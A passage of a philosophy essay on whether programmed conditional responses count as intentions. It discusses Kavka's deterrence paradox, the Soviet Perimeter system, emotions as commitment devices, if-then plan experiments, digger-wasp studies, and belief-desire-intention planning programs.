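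A deterrent intention is a conditional intention that someone has in order to prevent its condition from occurring. Kavka calls such intentions "self-stultifying", since one that succeeds is never carried out. The nation's intention to retaliate is meant to prevent an enemy missile attack, whereas Paul's intention to leave the party if his rival arrives does nothing to keep the rival away. Deterrence is an autonomous effect of the intention. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, mentions others, such as making the person who has it more callous or more courageous.

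The defender's reason for wanting the intention doesn't depend on a desire to retaliate, and she may have none. Kavka thinks it would be right for her to form the intention, given what it would prevent, even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

He then argues that a rational and morally good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate. She knows that she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. She is not morally good if she doesn't treat them as conclusive for her, and not rational if she does but is still disposed to retaliate. A pledge to retaliate would only be an attempt to form the intention, like Paul's muttering about the toxin. Even if the pledge left her disposed to retaliate, he argues, the disposition would not be a rational intention, because it would not come from her view of the reasons for retaliating.

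That argument is only about *rational* intentions. A disposition with no basis in reasons might still be an irrational intention, so the argument does not by itself show that a machine cannot have intentions.

Whether a defender can rationally intend to retaliate also depends on what she cares about. In his later book, Kavka describes someone who is indifferent to the enemy's civilians and wants to see offenders suffer. Her problem is only moral, because she can rationally intend to retaliate, and rationally do it. Revenge gives her the sort of reason that Paul lacked for drinking the toxin.

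### Three agents who could retaliate

A defender whose threats nobody believes can pass control of the retaliation to what Kavka calls a "retaliation-agent". Writers on conflict had considered two kinds: people strongly motivated to punish the offence and machines programmed to retaliate. Kavka adds a third, the defender's own future self.

The person who is eager to punish plainly has the intention, because he is settled on retaliating if the attack comes, can say why, and could change his mind. The defender who appoints him intends to put him in charge but need not share his wish for revenge. An officer she appoints for his obedience is in a different position. Dworkin argues that people lower in the chain of command have only a conditional intention to obey their superiors' orders, not one to retaliate.

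A defender who relies on her future self can't form the intention to retaliate by pledging. She has to start a process, such as re-education, that will change her values until she can form it. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the habits of harder-working students. If the process works, the person who comes out of it really does intend to retaliate, because she now cares more about retribution than about innocent lives and so has what she regards as a reason. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks that such threats can be rational only if one first revises one's aims so that carrying out the threat would serve the new ones.

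In his later book, Kavka remarks that an automatic retaliator, "poor machine that it is", has no intentions at all, but he gives no argument for this. He also denies that the person who installs it intends to retaliate. In his view, she installs it intending to prevent an attack, and at most she intends to risk starting a physical process that may end in retaliation.

The 1978 paper distinguishes between deliberately taking a risk that someone will die and risking becoming a person who kills deliberately, which helps to separate the machine from the altered self. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger takes the first kind of risk. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang takes the second, because the gang may change him into someone who would kill. The defender who sets out to corrupt herself is like the youth. On Kavka's description, the defender who installs a machine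 is more like the driver, since no one will later decide to kill.

Dworkin tests what the owner of a retaliatory device intends by comparing two imaginary devices. Both deflect half of all incoming missiles. An "autoretaliator" sends them to targets its owner has chosen, in this case the enemy's cities. A "bounce-back" device can only send them back to where they came from, which may be near cities. If the enemy moved his civilians to safety, the owner of the autoretaliator would have to aim it at them again to maintain her threat. If the enemy moved his missiles away from the cities, the owner of the bounce-back device would not need to change anything. The danger to civilians is therefore part of the first owner's plan, while the second owner only foresees it as a result of hers.

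Kavka accepts that the two owners would behave differently in such circumstances, but he doubts that this makes the autoretaliator impermissible. Dworkin's test still seems to me better than Kavka's description for deciding what the owner intends. If she would re-aim the device whenever the civilians moved, she intends that an attack should lead to the destruction of cities. This gives the machine a derived intention, like the lock's, but she no longer needs to intend to *do* anything when the attack comes.

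Dworkin says that a retaliation machine differs from ordinary deterrence only in that "it is impossible to alter one's intentions". This is not quite right, because the person who set up the machine can still change her intention. Suppose she is horrified when she sees the enemy's missiles coming and wants to call off the retaliation, but the machine fires anyway. She has dropped her intention to retaliate, although she could not alter the outcome.

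Dworkin notes that because she can no longer change her mind, the machine makes the threat more credible, which lowers the chance of an attack, but makes retaliation more likely if an attack comes. To continue the invented figures, suppose that with human crews the threat cuts the chance of an attack to 2 percent, and that the crews would retaliate half the time. The expected harm is 0.02 × (100 + 50), or 3 units. A machine that always retaliates does better only if it cuts the chance of an attack below 1.5 percent. At 1 percent the expected harm is 2 units, but a 1 percent chance that the machine fires by mistake would add at least another unit and cancel the gain. Nobody has real figures of this kind, and Dworkin quotes a State Department official who had "never seen a calculation" despite hearing years of talk about calculated risk.

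He also describes how a conditional intention affects what a person does before its condition arises. Someone who has one makes sure that she will be able to act and will find out if the condition comes about. A retaliation machine has protected missiles and working sensors, but only because engineers protect and maintain them. If a sensor fails, the machine does nothing about it unless someone has designed it to respond.

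### Automatic retaliation as an alternative to intending

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) lists automatic retaliation as one of four ways to deter an enemy without forming the intention to retaliate. The other three are pretending to have the intention, making the enemy fear uncontrolled rage, and leaving him uncertain what will happen. Where one of the four is a better option than forming the intention, the paradox does not arise.

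Lewis has a reason to distinguish automatic retaliation from an intention to retaliate. He agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, and he rejects Gauthier's earlier view that if a plan is rational, carrying it out is rational too. But he thinks that anyone who intends to retaliate uselessly is vengeful. This applies even to the missile crews, who may have formed the intention for the best of reasons, to protect their country. A defender who installs a machine can ensure the same retaliation without anyone having to become vengeful.

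Lewis doubts, however, that real crews have any such intention. After a nuclear attack, the American commander-in-chief would not know how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more missiles to fire, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Lewis hopes and believes that American forces intend to counterattack only if it would be right, and only in a way that would be right. A person can have this intention without knowing in advance what it will require of her. A machine that fires when certain sensors trip cannot replace this intention, because somebody would have to judge, with very little information, whether a counterattack would be right.

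Lewis argues that intentions should not be inferred from plans, so the United States' detailed plans for all-out retaliation do not show that it intended to carry them out. Military planners produce many options, some of which no one intends to follow, and these may still frighten an enemy who reads about them. A written instruction to respond to a certain attack with a certain strike has the form of a conditional intention, but it can sit in a file for years without anyone intending to follow it. If a program's rule is an intention, then, something besides its form must make it one. One possibility is that the rule, unlike the plan in the file, controls what happens.

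Kavka discusses a policy called "No Intention" that is almost the reverse of automatic retaliation. A country keeps its weapons and plans, so it could still retaliate, but its leaders put off deciding whether to do so unless an attack comes. With automatic retaliation, the response is settled in advance, and nobody needs to remain resolved to carry it out.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed a system of this kind, called Perimeter and known informally as the Dead Hand. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes it as "partially automatic" in an article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, the specialist whose job was to perfect it. Perimeter was meant to launch a retaliatory strike if a nuclear attack had killed the Soviet leadership. Command missiles in flight would transmit launch codes to the missiles that had survived on the ground.

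Accounts differ over what would launch the command missiles. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, gives the best-known version. If the system detected signs of a nuclear strike, it checked for a link to the General Staff. If there was a link and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down on the assumption that officials were alive to give the order. If there was no link, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. On this account, the detection and the transfer of authority were automatic, but a human crew decided whether to launch.

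*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports other evidence from interviews collected for the Pentagon. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a fully automatic version to the interviewers. A combination of light, radioactivity and excess air pressure would set it off, and there was "no need for anyone to push a button". He added that the system was normally off and would be activated only in a crisis.

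Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said that he and his subordinates had designed the system and its sensors, gave a different account nine months later. He told Hines and colleagues in an interview that two senior officials approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it and the automatic trigger "was never realized". Korobushin was the adviser who persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

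In the interviews reported by Burr and Savranskaya (2009) in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said that the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in crises. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, takes the interviews to reveal a "shocking possibility" that the system was fully automatic.

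I find the version with a human crew more likely. Surikov had little reason to deny that the military had adopted his own design, and Danilevich's account agrees with his. But these accounts are former officials' memories, some recorded only in an interviewer's notes, and they do not rule out Korobushin's version.

The two versions require a human intention at different points. In Korobushin's, the last human decision is to switch the system on, and whoever did so might well intend that an attack should bring retaliation. In the other, the crew themselves would decide whether to launch. No order would come from above, so they could not merely intend to obey one, as Dworkin's subordinates do. Before the crisis, an officer in the bunker might already have decided to launch, or might never have made up his mind. The system would work the same way in either case until he had to act.

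If the purpose of Perimeter was to deter the United States, secrecy was a disadvantage. Smith says the American expert Bruce Blair revealed the first details only in 1993. An automatic response that the enemy doesn't know about can ensure retaliation, but it can't deter him, any more than a secret intention can.

Several nuclear states have since promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises concern who has control, and a government could make them whatever it thought about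 machine intentions. They do preserve the chance that someone will see a reason not to fire, which an automatic trigger removes.

### Anger and guilt as ways of binding oneself

Premise 2 of the argument is that an intention engages a person emotionally. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), gave similar explanations of why emotions might matter here. Both argue that emotions can make a threat or a promise believable when self-interest would not.

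Frank gives the example of a briefcase worth 200 dollars. If a thief takes it, the owner can get it back by going to court, but he will lose 300 dollars in earnings. An owner who thinks only about money won't go to court, and a thief who knows this can safely steal from him. If the owner is known to get angry and go to court whatever it costs, the thief will leave the briefcase alone. Acting on his anger would cost the owner money, but he will probably not have to, because the anger deters the thief.

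Guilt makes promises credible in the same way. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a business partner can be trusted even when she could cheat without being caught, so she gets opportunities that a purely calculating person does not. Frank adds that people can often recognise such emotions because they show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake.

Anger helps with what MacIntosh calls the "reversion problem". A calculating defender, like Paul once the payment is settled, has no reason to keep her intention after deterrence has failed, and her enemy can foresee this. An angry defender may retaliate anyway, because anger can keep her committed when calculation would not.

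If emotion's role in an intention is to make a threat credible, a program can replace it. Suppose a briefcase has a tracking tag, and a program that the owner cannot switch off files charges whenever someone takes it from his office. A thief who knows about the program has as much reason to leave a placid owner's briefcase alone as a hot-tempered owner's. A retaliation machine replaces anger in the same way on a much larger scale, and fear will not stop it from retaliating. States inside language models that resemble emotions in their effects might also play this role, whether or not the models feel anything.

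The program is an imperfect replacement for the owner's anger. If a colleague took the briefcase by mistake and returns it with an apology, the owner's anger will probably fade, but the program will already have filed the charges. Anger holds a person to a course of action while leaving some room to respond to reasons. A more elaborate program could allow for mistakes and apologies, though, so this objection applies only to the simple program.

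On this reading, premise 2 adds little to the argument against machine intentions. Emotion would matter because it leads people to carry out their threats and keep their promises, and premise 1 already requires commitment over time.

### Caring about the outcome

Lewis's account of vengefulness suggests a difference between a person who threatens retaliation and a machine built to carry it out. Lewis thinks that the wish to avenge one's country is inseparable from love of it. He doubts that someone who felt no hostility at all towards his country's enemies could truly love it. The anger that makes such a person's threat believable comes from caring about his country. The machine responds in the same way but does not love any country.

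The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that people understand ordinary stories partly because they have a sense of who they are and lives that can go well or badly. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes "reckoning", the kind of calculation at which computers excel, from "judgment". Judgment requires a commitment to the world itself, so that whoever judges cares whether their picture of it is right.

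In the Korobushin interview, the interviewer asked whether something like an earthquake could set off the Dead Hand by accident, and Korobushin answered that the system was not on. But suppose an earthquake struck during a crisis, when the system was on, and other faults produced the remaining signals needed for launch. The machine would fire just as it would after an attack, and it has no point of view from which anything would have gone wrong. An officer who suspected an earthquake would be desperate to find out, since millions of people might be about to die for nothing. Her caring would affect the decision, because it would lead her to check whether the condition for launching had really been met.

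One reply is that people can intend something calmly, so premise 2 is false if it means that every intention comes with a felt emotion. Dworkin mentions his own intention to repay a loan unless the lender forgives it. Most people who intend to repay a loan feel nothing in particular about it, and they intend it no less than someone who lies awake worrying about the debt. The officer in the bunker could be calm too, and Kavka's defender has no desire to retaliate at all.

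A supporter of the premise can answer that the calm borrower still cares, because she would mind if the payment failed. This is true of loans, but some intentions are so trivial that the person doesn't mind when they fail. Someone who decides to take the left-hand staircase, finds it closed and takes the other one may not mind at all, though she presumably cares about getting upstairs or about whatever she is going there to do.

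The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about who can intend than as a claim about each intention. On this reading, only someone to whom things matter can intend anything, even though she has no feelings about many of her intentions. This is also closer to what Haugeland and Cantwell Smith say about computers. Neither the sensors wired to a missile nor the program that guards the briefcase meets this requirement. But these are very simple systems. Kavka and Lewis both treat automatic retaliation as something other than intending, and neither asks whether anything could matter to a more complicated system.

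## If-then plans in people and a fixed routine in a wasp

People also give themselves rules of the form "if this happens, do that", often because they doubt that they will act when the time comes. Paul knows that he lingers at parties, so he tells himself, "If the rival walks in, I will get my coat." He wants to leave without thinking about it again. If he then sees the rival and gets his coat almost automatically, he still seems to be doing what he intended. This is a problem for the view that a programmed response is not an intention because it is automatic.

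### How an if-then plan works

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls these plans *implementation intentions*. As Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) explain in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions*, a *goal intention* specifies only what a person wants to achieve, such as getting fit. An implementation intention also specifies a situation and what the person will do in it: "If situation Y arises, then I will initiate goal-directed behavior Z!" Someone who wants to get fit might plan to go jogging when she comes home in the evening.

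Psychologists use the word "intention" loosely here. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) write a goal intention as "I want to achieve goal X!", which most people would call a desire. An if-then plan is closer to an intention in the ordinary sense, because the person who makes one has decided when to act and what to do.

According to Sheeran and colleagues, a person who makes an if-then plan is quicker to notice the situation she has named, because it is already on her mind, and the situation then prompts the act with little further deliberation. Habits work in much the same way but take many repetitions to form, whereas an if-then plan can be made in a moment. By making the plan, she passes control of the act to a cue in her surroundings, rather as Kavka's defender passes control of retaliation to a machine.

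Several experiments support this account. People who had planned to answer racist remarks at certain points did so faster than people who only had the goal of answering them. Plans worked equally well when people were busy with a second task, and also helped patients with schizophrenia and heroin users in withdrawal. In another experiment, participants planned to tell an unfriendly experimenter what they thought of her. When her picture flashed too briefly for them to notice, they responded faster to negative words and more slowly to positive ones. Participants who only had the goal showed no such change.

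Other psychologists doubt that the response is automatic. If it were, a plan should protect people from forgetting even when other work takes up most of their attention. McDaniel and Scullin, in *Implementation intention encoding does not automatize prospective memory responding*, found that plans helped people remember but did not give them this protection. Carrying out a plan may therefore still require attention, which a lock does not need to follow its rule.

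### How much the plans help

In their first experiment, Sheeran and colleagues asked 85 undergraduates at a British university how many hours they intended to study outside class on each day of the coming week. On average, the students intended to study about 2.8 hours a day. The researchers then had some randomly chosen students write down where and when they would study each day. A week later, all the students reported how long they had studied.

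Planning made the most difference to students who already intended to study a lot. Among those whose goal was one standard deviation above the average, planners studied an estimated 1.41 hours a day more than non-planners. The difference was 0.74 hours for students with an average goal and 0.34 hours for those with a low goal, which could easily be chance. At the end of the week, planners and non-planners intended to study for similar amounts of time, so the plans do not seem to have worked by raising motivation.

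The students reported their own hours, which may not be accurate. The plan also mattered much less than the goal. How much students had intended to study accounted for 55 percent of the variation in their reported hours, and planning accounted for another 8 percent.

In *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect size, *d*, of 0.65. Here *d* is the difference between the average scores of people with and without a plan, divided by the standard deviation. Gollwitzer and Oettingen report that the tests had over 8,000 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.65 means the average planner does better than about 74 percent of people without a plan. In one study of cervical cancer screening, 92 percent of the women who planned when, where and how to make an appointment went for screening,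 compared with 69 percent of the others.

Researchers have since pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome measured. An effect of 0.27 means that the average person with a plan does better than only about 61 percent of people without one. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated, put their plans in if-then form and rehearsed them. In children, the average effect is about 0.31.

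These experiments show that if-then plans change what people do, unlike the military plans that Lewis thought might sit unused in a file.

### The gap between intention and behaviour

In surveys, people's intentions predict their behaviour fairly well. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53, so intentions account for 28 percent of the variation in behaviour. But a survey cannot show that the intentions caused the behaviour. Someone who intends to exercise may already exercise out of habit.

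*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of one randomly chosen group. Strengthening people's intentions by a *d* of 0.66 changed their behaviour by a *d* of only 0.36, equivalent to about 3 percent of the variation in what people did. McDermott contrasts this with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, so the exact size of the effect is not settled.

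These figures show how loosely intentions control behaviour, but the meta-analysis does not separate people who acted against an intention they still held from those who forgot, fell ill or changed their minds. A person who meant to exercise contradicts herself in the sense relevant to premise 3 only if she still intends to exercise, knows that it is time, and stays on the sofa.

By one estimate, people act on their good intentions only 53 percent of the time. A lock that closed only 53 percent of the times its sensor tripped would be defective. If-then plans make people more reliable, and so more like a working lock. It would be absurd to say that people intend less when they plan better, so reliability can't count against having an intention.

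### When people drop a plan and when they don't

If a person adopts a plan for the sake of a goal, the plan should affect their behavior only while the goal does. Sheeran and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which students solved picture puzzles and the instructions stressed accuracy. Half of the students planned to press the answer key as quickly as possible once they thought they had the answer. The others made a plan unrelated to speed. All the students then did a word search. For some students, the word search contained words such as "rapid" and "sprint", which the researchers hoped would activate the goal of being quick without the students noticing.

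Among students who had seen the speed words, those who planned to be quick took 4.0 seconds per puzzle, and those with the other plan took 6.6 seconds. Among students who had seen neutral words, the times were 5.4 and 6.1 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the plan worked only when the goal was active. The evidence is weak because only 40 students remained in the analysis and experiments with hidden cues have often failed to replicate. The experiment on study hours is more convincing, although students with low goals may have gained a little from planning in that experiment too.

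Legrand, Bieleke and colleagues (2017) looked instead at what happens when following a plan brings a penalty. *Nothing Will Stop Me?* describes a game in which female students saw a coloured card and then had to pick a card of the same colour as quickly as possible. Two of the four cards matched. One of these appeared 150 milliseconds before the rest, so picking it was the quickest response, but doing so brought a penalty. Some students had planned to press the key as soon as they saw a matching card, while others had only the goal of being quick.

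When the penalty was a burst of unpleasant noise, the planners persisted. They picked the early card 72 percent of the time in the first quarter of the game and 70 percent in the last, whereas the other students' rate fell from 74 to 60 percent. Planners also persisted when the penalty was pressing keys up to 30 times.

The result changed when students could lose points that improved their chance of winning 100 euros. They lost five points for the early card and only one for the later card. This time the planners fell from 72 to 31 percent, while the other students fell less, from 60 to 39 percent. Afterwards the planners also reported less commitment to being quick. Since their plan had not mentioned points, they seem to have let a new reason override it. The gradual fall could also be simple learning from punishment, which many animals can do, but the drop in commitment suggests that at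 least some students had reconsidered.

Other experiments show people sticking to plans that no longer make sense. Scientific American describes one in which the psychologist E. J. Masicampo asked volunteers to look up the actor Bill Murray's birth date after some online tasks. Those who planned to do it on the film site IMDb were much more likely to remember. But when the session ended early with Wikipedia on the screen, about two thirds of them overlooked it, while volunteers without such a specific plan used it to find the date.

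People can even carry out an intention after they know it is finished. Bugg and Scullin (2013) describe a task in which people judge whether strings of letters are words and also press Q whenever a certain target appears. The experimenters then tell them that the Q task is finished. When an old target appears again, young adults often press Q anyway. Bugg, Scullin and McDaniel (2013), in *Strengthening Encoding via Implementation Intention Formation Increases Prospective Memory Commission Errors*, found that making an if-then plan doubled the risk of this error in young and older adults. The same kind of error might lead someone to take a second dose of medicine.

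The person who presses Q is briefly much like the lock, because the rule still operates even though it no longer serves anything she intends. But she has accepted that the task is over, so pressing the key is a mistake by her own standard, and she can stop once she notices.

### Personal policies

Some if-then rules are general intentions that cover a whole class of occasions. Michael Bratman calls these *personal policies*, and one of his examples is buckling up whenever one drives. When a driver with this policy gets into her car, she forms the intention to buckle up now without weighing the risk of a crash again. She may not think about whether to buckle up at all, because not reconsidering can be one of the habits that Bratman defends.

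A person can hold a personal policy and still block it in a particular case. Suppose the driver is sitting in her parked car, sees a lorry rolling towards it, and drives off at once without her seat belt. She still has the policy and will buckle up as usual tomorrow. She also hasn't given in to temptation, as she would if she left the belt off because it creased her shirt.

This helps with the tension in premise 1 between commitment over time and responsiveness to reasons. The driver stays committed to the general intention while responding to reasons in the particular case. An engineer could program an exception for rolling lorries, but the driver didn't need one prepared in advance. She wears the belt to stay safe, and she can see that stopping to fasten it now would put her in danger.

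In computing, a policy specifies an action for every situation. Whatever a program does in a given situation is therefore already part of its policy, so it cannot count as blocking the policy. A program could do something like blocking only if it had a general rule and some way of deciding whether to apply it.

### The wasp that repeats itself

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of a creature that follows a rule blindly. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the popular version to a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The wasp paralyses a cricket and brings it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In Wooldridge's account, she did this 40 times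 in a row.

Wooldridge compared the routine to subroutines in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent, which he considered the opposite of what people feel themselves to be. Daniel Dennett used the story in 1973 as an example of a mechanistic explanation without intentional terms. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to describe the fear about free will that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

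The story fits Dennett's account of intention well. At first, an observer can predict the wasp's behaviour by supposing that she wants the cricket in the burrow and knows how to get it there. Once someone starts moving the cricket, the observer will predict better by dropping that assumption and expecting her to repeat the routine.

But Keijzer shows that wasps behave much less uniformly than in the story. Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who first reported the test in 1879, saw one wasp repeat the inspection 40 times, but in another colony of the same species he found wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp on three occasions, and each time she broke off the routine after four to seven repetitions. Wooldridge probably took the story from a book that mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph,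 but he left that result out.

In a more systematic test reported in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, and five gave up searching for the prey. The other four did not finish, for other reasons.

Repeating the visit can also be useful. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly a response to the danger of prey getting stuck in the nest. Walter Teschner, in a 1959 study of digger wasps, found that some go inside to turn round, so they have to learn another way of turning before they can skip the visit. He also watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep slope. Six times she failed to grab her caterpillar fast enough after turning round. The seventh time, she dragged it above the opening and held it back with her legs while she turned.

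Keijzer suggests that the wasp story appeals to people partly because they stop seeing an animal as an agent once an experimenter controls what it does. If so, that impression is a poor guide to whether the animal is an agent. Masicampo also set up his experiment so that his volunteers would overlook Wikipedia, but nobody concludes from this that they were mere mechanisms.

### A rule adopted for a reason

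Rigidity does not distinguish people's plans from the wasp's routine, because studies of each found both rigid and flexible individuals. Ten of Brockmann's wasps changed what they were doing, and most of Masicampo's planners missed an easy alternative. The tasks are too different to compare directly.

Dependence on a goal does not distinguish people's if-then plans from the wasp's routine either. Gerard Baerends, who studied digger wasps in the 1930s and 1940s, thought that a wasp's internal state determines which actions she is disposed to perform. In the state for drawing in a caterpillar, she performs only the actions that belong to that state. Similarly, the students solved puzzles faster only when the goal of speed was active. An engineer could make the lock behave this way by giving its rule two conditions, so that the lock closes if the alarm is on and the sensor trips.

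I think the difference is in how a rule's purpose affects the one who follows it. The wasp's inspection has a purpose, and natural selection presumably explains why wasps do it. But nothing in these experiments suggests that a wasp takes up the routine because of that purpose, or that she could drop it if she found it no longer served that purpose. The driver adopted her policy to stay safe, and she makes an exception for the same reason when the lorry comes towards her.

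Teschner's wasp on the slope is the best evidence against making this distinction too sharp. She changed her method after repeated failures and still got the caterpillar into the burrow, so she was at least flexible about means. It would be rash to say that no wasp has anything like an intention, but the observation does not show that this wasp could assess the routine itself.

As with an intention implanted by a hypnotist, who first thought of the rule matters less than why people follow it and when they stop. The card players got their plan from psychologists, but they adopted it to do well at the game and mostly stopped following it when it began to lose them points.

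If-then plans are therefore not counterexamples to premise 5. They can control what a person does with little or no thought at the time, but she still keeps them for a reason and can give them up. Suppose Paul learns during the party that the rival is coming to apologise. When the rival walks in, Paul may automatically take a step towards the coat rack, like the people who press Q after the task has ended, but he can turn round once he remembers. For a program's rule to be an intention in the same way, the program would have to be able to use the rule's purpose to decide whether to keep the rule.

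## Planning programs built to keep or drop their goals

Since the 1980s, programmers have built systems that store a goal, plan around it and sometimes give it up. They call these *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) programs and took the design from Bratman's theory that intentions are plans people keep unless they have reason to reconsider. *Planning Agents* names the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987, as the first one built. If any programs have intentions, these are obvious candidates, because their designers set out to copy what intentions do in people.

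Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) explained why a machine would need a state of this kind. In decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. An agent with unlimited computing power could recalculate this at every instant, as one of the programs facing Kavka's billionaire did. But real agents take time to calculate, and the longer they take, the more likely the world is to have changed in ways that undermine the calculation. An agent that stores a decision and does not reconsider it avoids much of this work.

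### One cycle of a delivery robot

In a BDI program, a "belief" is an entry in memory about the world, a "desire" is an outcome the program could pursue, and an "intention" is an outcome it has adopted, usually with a plan attached. Whether the entries deserve these names is in dispute. Suppose a robot in an office building has adopted the goal of delivering a parcel to Room 12, on the third floor, by half past two. Its program repeats the same cycle many times a minute:

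1. *Update beliefs.* The robot's camera picks up a notice on the lift, so the program replaces "the lift works" with "the lift is out of order".
2. *Generate options.* Two requests have come in by radio, one to collect a letter from the second floor and one to take a box across the street straight away. The program lists both as things it could do.
3. *Filter the options against current intentions.* Crossing the street would make the parcel late, so the program discards that option without working out what it would be worth. The letter is on the way, so it stays on the list. Some designs also let urgent options through the filter, such as clearing the corridor during a fire alarm, even if they conflict with the current plan.
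4. *Adopt a plan.* The program adds the letter to its intentions. It then searches a library of ready-made plans for a way to the third floor without the lift, and picks the ramp. It leaves the search for Room 12 until the robot is upstairs.
5. *Act.* The robot carries out only the next step, which is to roll towards the ramp.
6. *Decide whether to reconsider.* The program checks quickly for signs that the delivery needs rethinking, such as a blocked ramp or a message from the sender. If it finds none, it returns to the first step with its intentions unchanged.

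The plan library consists largely of conditional rules, such as "if the lift is out of order, take the ramp", and the rule in the electronic lock could be one of them. The designers reserve the term "intention" for the stored goal of delivering the parcel, which determines which rules the program uses and which requests it discards. So even if the argument against machine intentions is right about a single rule, it could be wrong about a program that contains many.

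A critic could answer that the whole cycle is just one long preset rule from inputs to outputs. In a sense it is, but if that counts as a "programmed conditional response", so does everything a computer does. The simplicity of the lock would then no longer be evidence for premise 4, which says that such a response does none of what intentions do in people.

### When a program may drop a goal

How long should the robot keep trying to deliver the parcel? In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, approached this by defining intention in terms of beliefs and goals. Their main notion is a *persistent goal*:

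P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)]

Here x is the agent and p is what it wants to be true. BEL means that the agent believes something, GOAL means that something is true in every future the agent has chosen to aim for, and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEFORE means that the first item in the brackets must become true before the second can. In words, the agent has the goal that p will be true later and believes that p is not true now. It will not give up the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

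An intention to do an action a is a persistent goal of a special kind:

INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, [BEL(x, HAPPENS a)]?; a))

The question mark means that the condition before it must hold just before the action. The agent's persistent goal is therefore to have done a after believing that it was about to do a. Requiring this belief rules out some accidents. If the robot hits a doorstop and unexpectedly tips the parcel into Room 12, it has not carried out an intention to deliver the parcel.

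The definition also distinguishes what an agent intends from what it merely expects. The robot's program may predict that its wheels will wear down the carpet on the ramp. If someone has replaced the carpet with tiles, the robot still delivers the parcel and does not try to wear down a carpet elsewhere, because the wear was never a persistent goal.

This definition, however, makes an agent fanatical about its goals. If the recipient says she no longer wants the parcel, the robot has to keep trying to deliver it, because the delivery is neither complete nor impossible. Likewise, an agent with a persistent goal of drinking Kavka's toxin would drink it even after the money had arrived. Cohen and Levesque therefore let a goal depend on a further condition, q, such as that the recipient wants the parcel. The agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false.

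That partly matches the driver's ability to keep or suspend the seat-belt policy in light of its purpose. But the program can use only a purpose that someone has recorded. If the parcel starts to leak acid and nobody has connected leaks with the reasons for delivering parcels, the robot will still take it to Room 12.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a different logic of intention in 1991. *Intention is commitment with expectation* distinguishes logics that define intention in terms of simpler notions from those that treat it as basic. Rao and Georgeff treated it as basic and then compared three strategies for keeping an intention.

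| Commitment | When the program drops the intention | What the delivery robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Only when it believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying to reach Room 12 after builders have bricked up the door |
| Single-minded | When it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | Gives up at the bricked-up door, but keeps going if the recipient cancels |
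| Open-minded | When it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Gives up if the recipient cancels and the program removes the goal |

A blindly committed program keeps its intentions by rejecting any belief that conflicts with them. The robot's program, for example, would not record that the door was bricked up. It avoids one form of self-contradiction, intending what it believes to be impossible, but only by keeping out the facts that would produce the conflict, much as people in denial do.

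Single-minded commitment is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but the two differ when the program is unsure whether its goal can be achieved. Suppose the robot finds the door locked and has no information about another way in. Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps the goal until it believes there is no way in, whereas a single-minded agent drops the intention as soon as it stops believing there is one.

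Open-minded commitment lets a program respond to the widest range of reasons, since the program can drop an intention it could still carry out. But the strategy does not specify when a goal should change. The robot's goal disappears because the recipient cancels, whereas Paul could work out for himself that leaving the party was no longer worth it.

### Bold and cautious programs in Tileworld

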